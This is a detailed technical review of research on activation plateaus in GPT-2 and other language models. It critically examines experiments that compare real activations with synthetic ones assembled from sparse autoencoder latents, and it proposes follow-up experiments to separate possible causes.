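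LayerNorm, which rescales the vector before each block processes it, was another possible cause of the plateaus. A small push changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one, so the push has a larger effect after both are rescaled to a standard length. Shinkle and Heimersheim noticed that the residual stream vector got shorter near the plateau boundary, where this effect would produce a jump. To test this, they used a version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and Schaeffer (2025, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*) had removed LayerNorm through further training, with a small loss of accuracy. The curves were almost identical to those of the ordinary model.

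LayerNorm is thus not essential to the plateaus, but it may still contribute to them in models that have it. The altered model originally had LayerNorm, and its MLPs may have come to replace LayerNorm's effect during the further training. A model trained without LayerNorm from the start would be a cleaner test.

### Where the MLPs are sensitive

The last step was to look at how the MLPs behave along the path. The Jacobian of an MLP block at a given input is the matrix of its rates of change:

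J_ij = ∂y_i / ∂x_j

where x_j is the jth entry of the input and y_i the ith entry of the output. Shinkle and Heimersheim summarized each Jacobian by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A large value means that small changes to the input can change the output a lot.

The Jacobian norm peaked at the plateau boundary, where later activations also moved furthest from one interpolation step to the next. Activations move fast at a boundary by definition, but the high norm also shows that the MLPs themselves are unusually sensitive there. However, the norm combines all directions of change, including many that the path never takes, so Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest measuring the rate of change along the path itself.

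This could produce plateaus because an MLP adds nearly the same amount to neighboring vectors where it is insensitive, which barely changes the distance between them, but can push them apart where it is sensitive. Suppose the two original activations are 10 apart and x lies between them, 2 away from A, so d = 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2. If a layer stretches only the region around the boundary until the originals are 40 apart, x is still 2 away from A, but d falls to 2 / (2 + 38) = 0.05. The next layer can reduce d further in the same way.

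In this example the disturbance becomes small compared with the distance between the two originals, but it doesn't shrink in absolute terms. A flat curve of d could therefore mean that layers cancel errors or that they spread different activations further apart, and the Jacobian norm alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

Researchers have seen similar stretching in classifiers. In *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2023) trained a small network with three hidden layers to sort points by which side of a wavy line they were on. All three layers came to magnify the area near the line, which may make close cases easier to tell apart.

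Shinkle and Heimersheim also measured the density of polytope boundaries along the interpolation. They counted how many neurons switched on or off at each step, relative to how far the MLP's input had moved. GPT-2's activation function is smooth, so they treated a neuron as on when its output was positive. In most layers, the density had a medium-sized peak at the plateau boundary, and there was no such peak for the pair of texts without plateaus. This agrees with the prediction by Black and colleagues if the two plateaus count as different classes. It also suggests that a plateau boundary is a place where many polytope boundaries lie close together, rather than a single special one.

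### A definition, and the limits of continuity

None of these papers defines a plateau exactly, but Nonaka's thesis proposal, *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (January 2026), offers a definition. Let f be the part of the network that processes an activation a, and choose a radius r. The inputs whose outputs lie within r of f(a) may form several separate pieces, and the plateau P_r(a) is the connected piece that contains a. One can move continuously from a to any other point of the plateau while the output stays within r of f(a).

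Under this definition, the plateau around a for a larger r contains the plateau for a smaller r. If the balls around f(a) and f(b) don't overlap, neither do the plateaus around a and b. A distant region that gives the same output isn't part of the plateau if no path of similar outputs connects it to a.

Nonaka then argues from continuity. If a function is continuous, its output stays within any chosen distance of its original value as long as its input changes little enough. The last layer is continuous, so some ball around its input maps entirely into the ball of radius r around the final output. The layer before it is continuous too, so some ball around that layer's input maps into the ball around the last layer's input, and so on back to a. Every activation therefore has a ball of some size around it that belongs to its plateau.

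However, this holds for every vector. A covariance-matched random activation also has such a ball, and so does any activation in a network with random weights, as Nonaka notes. The argument proves that a plateau exists in his sense, but not how large it is, and real and random activations in GPT-2 differed in the size of their plateaus. Even the function f(x) = 3x, which nobody would describe as having plateaus, has a "plateau" of radius r/3 around every point.

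For the same reason, continuity doesn't explain why plateaus grow with the number of layers. Nonaka suggests that it does, since vectors that enter one of the balls can't escape from the later ones. But the balls may get smaller with each step back through the layers. With ten layers that each double their input, the radius is r/1024, and an eleventh such layer would halve it again. Whether extra layers enlarge the plateau depends on what they learned, which is why Nonaka plans to follow plateaus through training.

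### A plateau belongs to the vector and the layers

Nonaka's definition makes explicit that the plateau depends on f as well as on a. The experiments support this, since holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus in GPT-2 Large even though the inserted vectors stayed the same. A vector's own properties therefore can't determine whether it has a plateau.

Synthetic activations are usually built to match properties of real activation vectors. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares real and synthetic activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the synthetic activations were random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Others were "shuffled" by taking each entry from a different real activation, which keeps the mean and spread of every entry but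 breaks the relations between entries.

They moved vectors along circles, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the output of a group of layers changed with the angle. On a circle through two real activations, there was typically a barrier between them, a stretch where the output changed fast. Two synthetic activations generally lay in the same region, with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with scores between 0.938 and 0.996 across the models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to the MLPs, partly based on their own observations.

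Finlayson and colleagues' results partly differ from the GPT-2 measurement. Around a single vector, the speed of the output didn't distinguish real activations from synthetic ones, since the covariance-matched and shuffled vectors also lay in slow regions. In GPT-2, the output started to change immediately around covariance-matched activations. Finlayson and colleagues measured speed over short stretches of layers (16 to 19 in Llama, for example) rather than at the model's final output, which may explain some of the difference. In the newer models, synthetic vectors seem to lack the boundaries between flat regions more than the flat regions themselves.

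The layers also change synthetic vectors. In these models, real activations usually grew somewhat longer from layer to layer, while covariance-matched and shuffled ones tended to shrink at many layers. After passing through more layers, the synthetic vectors began to grow at nearly the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model moves synthetic vectors towards the regions where real activations lie. If so, a measurement late in the model partly reflects this correction, not just the inserted vector.

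Researchers who build synthetic activations can only match the statistics of real activations that they think of, and the MLPs may depend on others. This is one possible reason why the activations that Giglemiani and colleagues assembled from SAE latents had weaker plateaus than real ones.

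## Activations assembled from SAE latents, and the test of sensitivity

In his July report, Heimersheim worried that an SAE might learn a concept because it appears often in the text, even if the language model doesn't use it. Standard SAE training doesn't involve the model's later layers, so nothing in it prevents this. He proposed building artificial activations from SAE latents and checking whether GPT-2 responds to them as it does to real ones. He then supervised a team that ran this test at LASR Labs, a research program in London. Giglemiani and colleagues presented the results as a poster at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

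One of their two experiments pushes real activations towards the artificial ones and measures how soon the blowup occurs. Their main finding is that the artificial activations closely resemble real ones if the recipe controls for the firing frequency and cosine similarity of the latents. This finding depends heavily on how one measures the size of the push.

### The bag-of-latents hypothesis

An SAE describes an activation as a list of active latents and their strengths. According to the "bag of SAE latents" hypothesis, an activation has no further structure, so any collection of latents is as good as any other if their number and strengths are realistic. If this is true and we replace all the latents in a real activation with different ones, GPT-2 should respond to the result as if it came from some other text. If it's false, real activations contain latents only in certain combinations,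 and the later layers depend on this.

Taken literally, the hypothesis is hard to believe. In early layers, some latents just identify the current token. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Joseph Bloom, 2024) shows one that is active on the token "c" when it begins a longer word. A vector that combines this latent with one for a different token can't match any real position in a text, since each position holds only one token. The experiment is still informative, because nobody knew how much such contradictions affect the later layers.

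### Three recipes

Giglemiani and colleagues used Bloom's SAE for layer 1 of GPT-2 small. It has about 25,000 latents, 32 for each of the 768 dimensions, and explains 98.4% of the variance of the activations. About 83% of its latents are alive, and the rest are dead, meaning they almost never fire.

Giglemiani and colleagues found that real activations the SAE reconstructs well have about 21 active latents on average. The strongest latent accounts for about 49% of the total latent strength and the next for about 10%, so the choice of the strongest latent largely determines the vector's direction.

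All three recipes start from the base activation, the real activation that the researchers are about to push. They encode it with the SAE, keep the number of active latents and their strengths, and change which latents have those strengths.

**Synthetic-random** picks the new latents at random, which makes it the purest version of the bag of latents. Despite its name, it has little in common with a covariance-matched random activation, which isn't built from latents.

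**Synthetic-baseline** replaces each active latent with one drawn from the ten latents closest to it in firing frequency. For example, it replaces a latent that fires on one token in 500 with another that fires about as often.

**Synthetic-structured** also tries to reproduce how the latents' directions lie relative to each other:

1. Find the strongest latent of the base activation, t.
2. List the 100 latents closest to t in firing frequency, leaving out dead ones.
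3. From this list, take the latent t′ whose cosine similarity with t is closest to 0.42, and give it the strength of t.
4. For every other active latent l, measure its cosine similarity with t. Find a latent l′ that has the same cosine similarity with t′, and give it the strength of l.
5. Add up the new directions, multiplied by their strengths, and add the SAE's constant offset.

Suppose the base activation contains latents t, l and m with strengths 10, 2 and 1, where l has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with t, and m is perpendicular to t. All three recipes produce a vector with three latents of these strengths. In the structured version, the latent with strength 2 also has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the strongest one, and the latent with strength 1 is perpendicular to it. The structured recipe matches the strongest latent to its original in firing frequency but matches the others only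 in cosine similarity to the strongest latent, so it isn't simply the baseline recipe with an extra condition.

The number 0.42 is the average cosine similarity between two real activations, measured from the SAE's constant offset rather than from zero. It relates the new strongest latent to the old one, which isn't part of the new activation. Step 3 therefore controls how similar the synthetic activation is to the base activation, while step 4 controls its internal arrangement, and this difference matters a great deal for the results.

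None of the recipes accounts for which latents normally fire together, a problem Giglemiani and colleagues leave to future work. The recipes also don't account for how strong each latent usually is. A latent that never exceeds a strength of 3 on real text may receive a strength of 10 because the latent it replaces had that strength. Even the cosine similarities are only roughly right, since step 4 compares each latent with the strongest one but not with the others.

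The researchers push the base activation towards an altered copy of itself, which seems to make the test unfair. They report that their results didn't change when they copied from a different real activation instead.

### Measuring the blowup

Giglemiani and colleagues used ten-token passages and, like Heimersheim, changed the last token's activation just before layer 1. If A is the base activation, T the target and D the direction from A to T, scaled to length 1, then the changed activation after n steps is

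A(n) = A + 0.5 n D, with n running from 0 to 100

The full push is thus 50 long, comparable to the typical activation length of about 56. They ran 1,000 pushes for each type of target. The targets were synthetic activations, real activations from other passages, and covariance-matched random activations, whose mean and covariance they estimated from 32,000 real activations.

At each step, they measured the L2 (straight-line) distance between the activations after the last layer with and without the push. The blowup is the step where this distance rises most steeply.

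Heimersheim had mostly used KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities. Giglemiani and colleagues noticed that the KL divergence curve started flat and then rose suddenly even when they pushed the activation after the last layer, just before the model converts it into probabilities. No layers remain after that point to suppress a small change, so the shape may come from the measure or from the conversion.

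A calculation with two possible tokens shows how this happens. The model gives each token a score, and the difference s between the scores determines the first token's probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Let s fall evenly from 4 to −4, so that the probability drops from 98% to 2%. The KL divergence is then

- 0.3% of its final value after an eighth of the way
- 2% after a quarter
- 16% after half

This curve alone might suggest that the network is insensitive to small changes, even though the scores changed at a constant rate. KL divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so any smooth KL curve starts at a minimum, where it is flat. L2 distance doesn't have this problem, because it grows in proportion to the push if the network's response does.

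Lee and Heimersheim also found L2 distance more predictable, and reported that it grows linearly while the perturbation is small. The "plateau" in these curves is therefore a gentle slope. However, L2 distance also includes changes to the final activation that hardly affect the prediction.

For the comparison between recipes, the choice makes little difference. Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the experiment with KL divergence and got the same ranking.

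### The result with equal steps

| Target | Mean blowup step | Length of the push | KS against real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.11 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Synthetic-structured | 43.48 | 21.7 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic-baseline | 49.61 | 24.8 | 0.28 |
| Covariance-matched random | 52.49 | 26.2 | 0.45 |

Each step is 0.5 long, so a blowup at step 41.11 means a push of length 20.6, or 37% of the typical length of an activation. The push had to be 5.7 longer for random targets than for real ones, but only 1.2 longer for structured targets.

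The KS statistic compares whole distributions instead of averages. It is the largest difference, at any step, between the share of pushes toward real targets that have blown up by then and the same share for synthetic targets. It was 45 percentage points for random targets and 11 for structured ones. Two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution would differ by more than about 6 points only one time in 20, so even the structured targets probably aren't equivalent to real ones, though they come much closer than the random targets.

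Giglemiani and colleagues think that SAE latents capture more of the model's computation than random directions do, because synthetic-baseline did better than covariance-matched random. Synthetic-structured did better than synthetic-baseline, so they also think that the relationships between latents matter and that a real activation isn't just a collection of unrelated latents.

The ranking is the same when the blowup is located by area instead of by the steepest point. The area method compares the area under the curve with the area of a triangle below its latest point. It uses the whole curve up to that step, so one odd jump has less influence. The KS values were 0.09 for structured targets, 0.25 for baseline targets and 0.43 for random targets.

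The paper describes the blowups towards real targets as more localized than those towards random targets, but the standard deviations were 10.40 steps for real targets and 10.21 for random ones, so the blowups towards real targets were, if anything, slightly more spread out.

### The same results as a fraction of the way

The targets were not all equally far away. Imagine two targets that cause a blowup exactly halfway, one at a distance of 40 and the other at 50. With steps of 0.5, the blowups come at steps 40 and 50, and the nearer target seems to be the more sensitive direction. Giglemiani and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated the experiment with relative steps:

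A(n) = (1 − n/100) A + (n/100) T

Step 50 is now always the midpoint between the base activation and the target. They also tried two more types of target in both setups. One was synthetic-random, and the other was a structured activation without the 0.42 condition, so its strongest latent only had to match the original in firing frequency.

The table below gives their results, with the equal steps converted to lengths. The KS values for equal steps differ slightly from those above, apparently because they come from a separate run. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated as the average length of the push divided by the average fraction of the way.

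| Target | Length of push at blowup | KS, equal steps | Fraction of the way at blowup | KS, relative steps | Estimated distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 20.6 | 0 | 52% | 0 | 40 |
| Covariance-matched random | 26.2 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.62 | 40 |
| Synthetic-random | 25.7 | 0.39 | 55% | 0.19 | 46 |
| Synthetic-baseline | 24.9 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.27 | 44 |
| Synthetic-structured | 21.7 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.22 | 39 |
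| Structured without the 0.42 condition | 25.1 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.17 | 46 |

The estimate seems reliable enough, since Giglemiani and colleagues report an average distance of about 40 for both real and random targets. They also confirm that baseline targets were farther away than structured ones.

With relative steps, the structured recipe's lead over synthetic-baseline shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, and the recipe does slightly worse than synthetic-random, which has no structure.

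Dropping the 0.42 condition raises KS from 0.11 to 0.31 with equal steps, the same value as for synthetic-baseline, even though the other latents still have the right cosine similarities with the strongest one. With relative steps, dropping it lowers KS slightly. So the structured activations looked realistic with equal steps mainly because this condition places them at a realistic distance from the base activation, rather than because of how their latents are arranged.

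Requiring the strongest latent to point in a similar direction to the original brings the whole vector closer, because that latent carries about half of the total strength. Two vectors with the same length s and a cosine similarity of c are s√(2 − 2c) apart. This distance is 1.08 s when c is 0.42 and 1.34 s, about a quarter more, when c is 0.1.

All the real activations came from the last token of ten-token passages, so they may be similar to each other because they share features that represent this position. The interim report mentions that GPT-2 has such features and that they aren't sparse. A recipe that replaces every latent would lose these features, which would put its vectors further from the real ones.

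The paper's text about relative steps doesn't match its table. The text states that synthetic-structured and synthetic-baseline both outperform synthetic-random, but synthetic-random has the lowest KS of the three, and its mean and standard deviation are the closest to those for real targets. An earlier version by Giglemiani and colleagues contains the same sentence and numbers. The sentence would be correct for equal steps, where synthetic-random has the highest KS of the synthetic recipes.

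The exact order in the relative column may not be meaningful. The KS for synthetic-baseline with equal steps was 0.28 in one run and 0.31 in the other, so differences of 0.03 between recipes could be chance. It is safer to conclude that all the recipes did about equally well, though synthetic-baseline may be somewhat behind. There is no sign that matching firing frequencies helps.

The advantage over covariance-matched random activations remains and grows. With relative steps, the random targets had a KS of 0.62, while no sum of latents exceeded 0.27. Random and real targets were equally far away on average, so distance can't explain the difference between them.

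This still doesn't show that the SAE has found the right directions, because sparsity alone could be responsible. All the synthetic activations are sparse and get about half of their strength from a single latent, whereas covariance-matched activations are spread across many directions. One could test this explanation by giving 21 arbitrary directions the strengths of the base activation's latents and checking whether the resulting vectors do worse than synthetic-random. Giglemiani and colleagues didn't run that control.

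### Which way of counting is better

Relative steps aren't neutral either, because they are longer for more distant targets. Each step is 0.46 long for a target at a distance of 46, compared with 0.39 for a target at 39. If the blowup depended only on the length of the push, relative steps would make distant targets look more sensitive than they are. This could be why synthetic-random and the version without the 0.42 condition do so well with relative steps.

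One reason to prefer relative steps is that their results vary less. For real targets, the standard deviation was 14% of the mean with relative steps and 25% with equal steps, so the fraction of the way to the target predicts the blowup better than the length does. Nearly all blowups towards real targets came between 30% and 70% of the way. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 responds to the blend as a noisy version of the base activation until about 30%, with the target as the noise, and as if it were the target after about 70%.

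This agrees with Janiak and colleagues, who often found a plateau at each end of such a path and a boundary in between. A covariance-matched target has no comparable plateau, which may be why the blowup came later, at 65% on average.

The structured recipe keeps its advantage on at least one measure, the point where a curve first departs from a straight line. The researchers define this as the point where the slope has changed by more than 10% of its initial value. With relative steps, KS on this measure was 0.17 for structured, 0.27 for covariance-matched random and 0.37 for baseline targets. The baseline activations did worse than the random ones because their curves stayed straight the longest. Giglemiani and colleagues think that these curves start with a steeper slope, so it takes a larger change to exceed 10%. That makes the measure hard to interpret, but the result suggests that the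 structured recipe gets something right besides distance. They don't report this measure for synthetic-random, so it's unclear whether the structure explains the advantage.

### What the subtraction does to this test

Every direction in this experiment runs from the base activation to a target, so moving along it also removes part of the base activation. Lee and Heimersheim found the same flaw in the original direction experiments. Giglemiani and colleagues cite Lee and Heimersheim's paper but still use these directions.

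When the steps are equal in length, the flaw adds to the problem of distance. A push of length 20 replaces 51% of the base activation if the target is 39 away, but only 43% if it is 46 away. Structured targets are nearer, so pushing towards them removes the base activation faster. If this removal causes much of the blowup, the blowup will come earlier for structured targets for this reason alone.

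Relative steps only partly fix this. At a given step, every push has replaced the same share of the base activation, but a target that resembles the base activation adds some of it back. Suppose the target and the base activation are equally long, both measured from the SAE's offset, and have a cosine similarity of 0.42. Halfway to the target, the component along the base activation is still 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 71% of its original size. With a cosine similarity of zero, it would be 50%. Less similar targets may therefore cause an earlier blowup because they remove more of the base activation, not because their latents have more effect.

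This makes the conclusion about SAE latents less secure. When Lee and Heimersheim avoided the subtraction, real and covariance-matched directions had almost the same effect on GPT-2's output. Without the subtraction, the sensitivity test might therefore fail to separate even these two, in which case it could not rank the synthetic activations in between. But Lee and Heimersheim measured average KL divergence at layer 6, whereas Giglemiani and colleagues measured the position of the blowup by L2 distance at layer 1. When Lee and Heimersheim used L2 distance and pushed at layer 2, the subtraction made little difference, so the flaw may be less serious in Giglemiani and colleagues' test.

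One could settle this by pushing the base activation along the difference between two synthetic activations built from other passages, and comparing the result with that of pushing it along the difference between two real ones. This would remove nothing from the base activation, and all the pushes could have the same length.

The sensitivity test provides little evidence against the bag of latents. No recipe matched real targets exactly, but the unstructured bag came about as close as the structured version after the effect of distance was removed. Part of the remaining gap may come from the SAE rather than the choice of latents, because even the SAE's reconstructions of real targets had a KS of 0.11 with relative steps.

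### Other evidence against the bag

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested a related idea without building activations for the language model. If latents simply add up, describing a thing in more detail should add latents and leave the existing ones active. For example, the latents for "shovel" should stay active for "yellow shovel".

For 200 nouns, they compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" with versions that had one to five adjectives before the noun, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active without adjectives were inactive with them, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. Their main results are for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, but they saw similar patterns in models with up to 27 billion.

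An SAE could produce such losses even if the model's features do add up. To test this, Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic activations with 70 known features. In sufficiently wide SAEs, the latents active when two features occurred together were close to the union of those active for each feature alone. SAEs can therefore largely preserve the latents for both features when the features add up, which suggests that the losses in Gemma reflect something about its activations. But real activations differ from these synthetic ones in many ways, and the comparison doesn't show which difference accounts for the losses.

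Some of the losses are probably legitimate. In "This is a yellow shovel", the noun comes one place later and follows "yellow" instead of "a", so a latent that represents the noun's position or the previous word ought to change. Bolik and colleagues found that the lost latents were slightly harder to explain automatically than those that stayed active, and suggest that some of the lost latents depend on context. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network, usually on the noun itself, so the model may already have used the information they represented.

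Two other explanations seem insufficient. Interference from the adjective's latents could push a noun latent below its threshold, but Bolik and colleagues judge the losses too large for interference to explain. The losses could also come from feature absorption, in which a specific latent for yellow shovels replaces the general one for shovels. In that case, they would have expected a different pattern in Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reduce absorption, but the pattern was much the same.

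Their result concerns which latents occur together, so it supports the view that real activations are more than arbitrary collections of latents. It doesn't establish that GPT-2's later layers respond differently to an arbitrary collection. Testing this requires inserting the vectors into the model. It helps to start from the synthetic activation instead of pushing a real one towards it, because the result then depends on the region around the synthetic activation.

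## The plateau test that the assembled activations failed

Giglemiani and colleagues also used the assembled vectors as starting points for small perturbations. If a sum of SAE latents is a realistic activation, small changes to it should barely affect GPT-2's later layers. Heimersheim had predicted that such "artificial real" activations would have plateaus, although he meant real activations with a couple of latents added or removed. The team replaced all the latents at once, and the resulting vectors were clearly less stable than real activations. This was true even of the structured vectors, which had come close to real activations in the sensitivity test with equal steps.

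### What happened around each kind of vector

The team compared four kinds of starting vector: real activations, synthetic-baseline activations (which match the firing frequency of each latent), synthetic-structured activations (which match each latent's similarity to the strongest one), and covariance-matched random activations. They pushed each towards covariance-matched random activations in steps of 0.5, using the same layer, passages and token position as in the sensitivity test.

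For each push, they recorded the first step at which the activation after layer 11 had moved a distance of more than 20 from its original position. They call this the activation plateau step, or AP step. A late AP step means the activation after layer 11 changes slowly around the starting vector. They did this for 1,000 pushes and compared the distributions of AP steps.

Real activations had the latest AP steps and synthetic-baseline activations had the earliest. Structured and covariance-matched random activations fell in between, and their results looked similar. The paper presents these results as histograms and cumulative curves, without averages or KS values, so the order is clear but it's hard to tell how large the gaps are.

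Giglemiani and colleagues say in their abstract that the synthetic activations have "less pronounced" plateaus, but in their conclusion they say that the structured ones lack the characteristic plateaus altogether. The AP step supports only the weaker description. It records when a curve crosses one level, and a curve can cross early because its plateau is short or because it has none.

Surprisingly, the baseline recipe did worse than random draws. Its vectors are built from directions that an SAE learned from GPT-2, while a covariance-matched draw contains no particular features. One possible reason is that the recipes can lose the mean of real activations, which includes whatever all ten-token passages share, while the random draws keep it.

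Giglemiani and colleagues take the structured recipe's lead over the baseline recipe as a sign that relations between latents matter. The lead may instead come from the 0.42 condition, which accounted for most of the structured recipe's advantage in the sensitivity test. They report no plateau results for the structured recipe without this condition, or for synthetic-random, so we can't tell whether the condition also accounts for most of the lead here.

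A recipe can do well in the sensitivity test and badly in this one because every path in the sensitivity test began on the plateau of a real activation, and the assembled vector set only the direction and the end point.

### Reconstructions have plateaus

The SAE itself could have caused the failure, because its latents can't express every activation exactly and the part they miss might be what produces a plateau. To check this, Giglemiani and colleagues passed real activations through the SAE's encoder and decoder. The result is also a sum of SAE latents, but the latents and their strengths come from the encoder rather than from a recipe.

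They report that these reconstructions do have plateaus around them, though they give no numbers for this. They do give numbers for pushes towards reconstructions:

| Target | Blowup step, equal steps | KS | Blowup step, relative steps | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.11 | 0 | 51.60 | 0 |
| Reconstruction of a real activation | 41.49 | 0.02 | 53.34 | 0.11 |
| Covariance-matched random | 52.49 | 0.45 | 65.01 | 0.61 |

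With equal steps, a KS of 0.02 is well within what chance would produce in samples of this size. The gap with relative steps is larger, and the researchers attribute it to the SAE losing some information. Distance may explain part of it. Dividing the average push by the average fraction of the way puts the reconstructions about 2% nearer to the starting point than the real targets, so the same push covers a slightly larger fraction of the way. This would fit Gurnee's observation that SAE reconstructions tend to be too short.

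The dictionary can therefore express vectors with plateaus. The recipes use the same dictionary, number of latents and list of strengths, so the fault seems to lie mainly in which latents they combine and which strength each one gets. Giglemiani and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

However, the control is weak evidence that the latents are GPT-2's features, because a reconstruction lies very close to the original. The SAE leaves 1.6% of the variance unexplained, so a typical reconstruction error is about one eighth (the square root of 0.016) of an activation's typical distance from the mean. Real activations are about 40 apart, which puts them about 28 from their mean, so the error is around 3.5. Pushes towards other real activations caused a blowup only after a distance of about 20, so most reconstructions are probably still on the plateau of the activation they came from. Any method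 that copies activations this accurately should pass, even if its directions are not features of the model.

### Latents that don't belong together

Giglemiani and colleagues say one likely cause is that their recipes ignore which latents normally fire together. An assembled vector can contain a latent for a French word and another for a Python keyword. If no such mixture occurred during GPT-2's training, the model was never trained to respond stably to it. The experiments by Bolik and colleagues, in which adding adjectives to a noun switched off many of the noun's latents, also suggest that whether a latent fires depends on which others are active.

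In those experiments, the share of lost latents grew with depth. Bolik and colleagues think later layers may form a different internal concept for the more specific phrase. Most of this processing happens after GPT-2's layer 1, so recipes that ignore co-occurrence might do even worse at a later layer. But latents for two different tokens contradict each other even after little processing.

The researchers also concede that their vectors don't closely match the similarities between latents in real activations. Two active latents in a real activation have an average cosine similarity of 0.29, and the average similarity to the strongest latent is 0.18. The structured recipe controls only the similarities to the strongest latent, which leaves the other pairs almost unconstrained. Two directions that each have a similarity of 0.18 to a third can have any similarity to each other between −0.94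 and 1.

With 21 active latents, only 20 of the 210 pairs include the strongest one. These 20 pairs matter more than their number suggests, since the strongest latent has about 49% of the total strength. The other pairs still affect the length of the vector. If the directions have length 1, the squared length of their sum, measured from the SAE's constant offset, is

|Σ c_i d_i|² = Σ c_i² + 2 Σ c_i c_j cos(d_i, d_j)

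where the second sum runs over all pairs. Suppose the strongest latent has 49% of the total strength, the next has 10%, and the other 19 share the rest equally. With the average similarities of real activations, the sum is 0.65 times as long as the total strength. If all the latents were perpendicular, it would be only 0.51 times as long, or 22% shorter. If the recipe reproduces the similarities to the strongest latent and the other pairs are only as similar as this implies (0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.03), the sum is about 8% shorter than a real one.

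So latents that don't resemble each other produce vectors that are too short, even at realistic strengths. This is an estimate from averages, and Giglemiani and colleagues don't report the lengths of their vectors.

The strengths may be unrealistic too, since each new latent inherits the strength of the one it replaces. The researchers don't discuss this as a cause, but they could test for it with little compute by passing the assembled vectors through the SAE again. If the encoder returned different latents from the ones used to assemble the vectors, the vectors wouldn't be the intended combinations.

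### Length and the threshold of 20

Length is unlikely to be the main problem, though it could matter because LayerNorm makes GPT-2 more sensitive to pushes on short vectors. Covariance-matched random activations are built to have the same average squared length as real ones, but their surroundings were still much less flat. The offset that all the assembled vectors share also makes the differences in total length smaller than the estimates above suggest.

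The threshold is a more serious concern. Suppose two vectors have no plateau, and the distance after layer 11 rises in a straight line for both, by 0.5 per step for the first and 1 per step for the second. They cross the threshold of 20 at steps 40 and 20, so the first seems to have a plateau twice as large, although the curves have the same shape. The initial slope varied between the curves that Giglemiani and colleagues measured, so some of the differences in AP step could reflect how strongly the last layer responds overall.

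Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran into this problem when they measured plateaus in newer models. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but some directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as others, measured by KL divergence, so the least sensitive never reached the threshold and the most sensitive crossed it almost at once. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. The scale of the L2 distance also varied a lot between their starting activations, even though all of them were real.

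This doesn't cast much doubt on the difference between real and covariance-matched random activations, because Heimersheim's July curves for the two also differed in shape. For the assembled activations, the AP step is the main evidence. Dividing each curve by its final value, as Janiak and colleagues did, would show whether the assembled activations have shorter plateaus or just larger responses. The relative distance in *Activation Plateaus* would also show this, if the path ended at a second activation with known later activations.

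### A vector in the wrong place

Unlike a real activation, an assembled one doesn't fit the text before it, and later layers can compare it with the earlier tokens through attention. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) gives some reason to think that models detect such mismatches. The models it tested could locate a sentence whose activations the researchers had disturbed. The researchers rejected the explanation that the models relied on how likely the sentence was, and they speculate that models track how far an activation is from what would be expected at that layer and token.

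But a mismatch with the preceding text doesn't seem to be enough to destroy a plateau. When Janiak and colleagues inserted real activations into passages they didn't come from, the curves often ended in a second plateau. Heimersheim describes the real starting points in his July measurement as activations from unrelated inputs, and those had clear plateaus in GPT-2 itself. These activations were out of place, but each was still consistent with some token in some text. A sum of unrelated latents may not be consistent with any token, and inserting real activations doesn't test that.

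### Layers that learned from real text

Lawrence Chan's comment on the July report suggests a broader explanation, that nothing in training pushed GPT-2 to be stable around vectors that text never produces. Shinkle and Heimersheim cite a similar finding in image classifiers. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak and colleagues, 2018) found that networks were least sensitive to small changes near their training data. GPT-2's MLPs, which produce the plateaus, might be insensitive near real activations for the same reason.

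This is compatible with all the explanations above. It predicts that a vector far enough from real activations will lack a normal plateau, but it doesn't identify which difference matters. An assembled vector could have the wrong latents, similarities and length at once.

There may also be less room for new combinations of features than there would be if features combined freely. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Heimersheim describes replacing each activation with the nearest of several thousand cluster centers. This alone explained 72 to 87% of the variance, compared with more than 90% for many SAEs. Real activations seem to gather around a limited number of points, so an assembled vector could land between clusters even if each of its latents is good.

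One could check this by measuring the distance from each assembled vector to the nearest real activation in a large sample. If that distance predicted the AP step equally well for every recipe, the details of a recipe would matter only because they affect how close its vectors are to real ones.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

A good first experiment would use Heimersheim's original design. A researcher could encode a real activation, replace one latent, then two, and so on up to all 21, and measure the plateau each time. The series begins with a reconstruction, which has a plateau, and ends with an assembled activation. Replacing the weakest latents first in one series and the strongest first in another would show whether the plateau depends mainly on the dominant latent.

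The changes below would then test particular causes.

| Suspected cause | Change | Result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that don't occur together | Combine the strongest latent of one real activation with the weaker latents of another that has the same strongest latent | Larger plateaus than with arbitrary weaker latents |
| Wrong similarities between latents | Match the similarities of all pairs, using latents that rarely occur together | Larger plateaus than with the structured recipe |
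| Unusual strengths | Keep the latents of a real activation and shuffle the strengths of the weaker ones | Smaller plateaus than around the reconstruction |
| Wrong length | Rescale assembled vectors to the length of the original activation | Larger plateaus |
| Fixed threshold | Divide each curve by its final value | A smaller gap between real and assembled vectors |
| Mismatch with the preceding text | Insert real activations from other passages | Smaller plateaus around the transplants |

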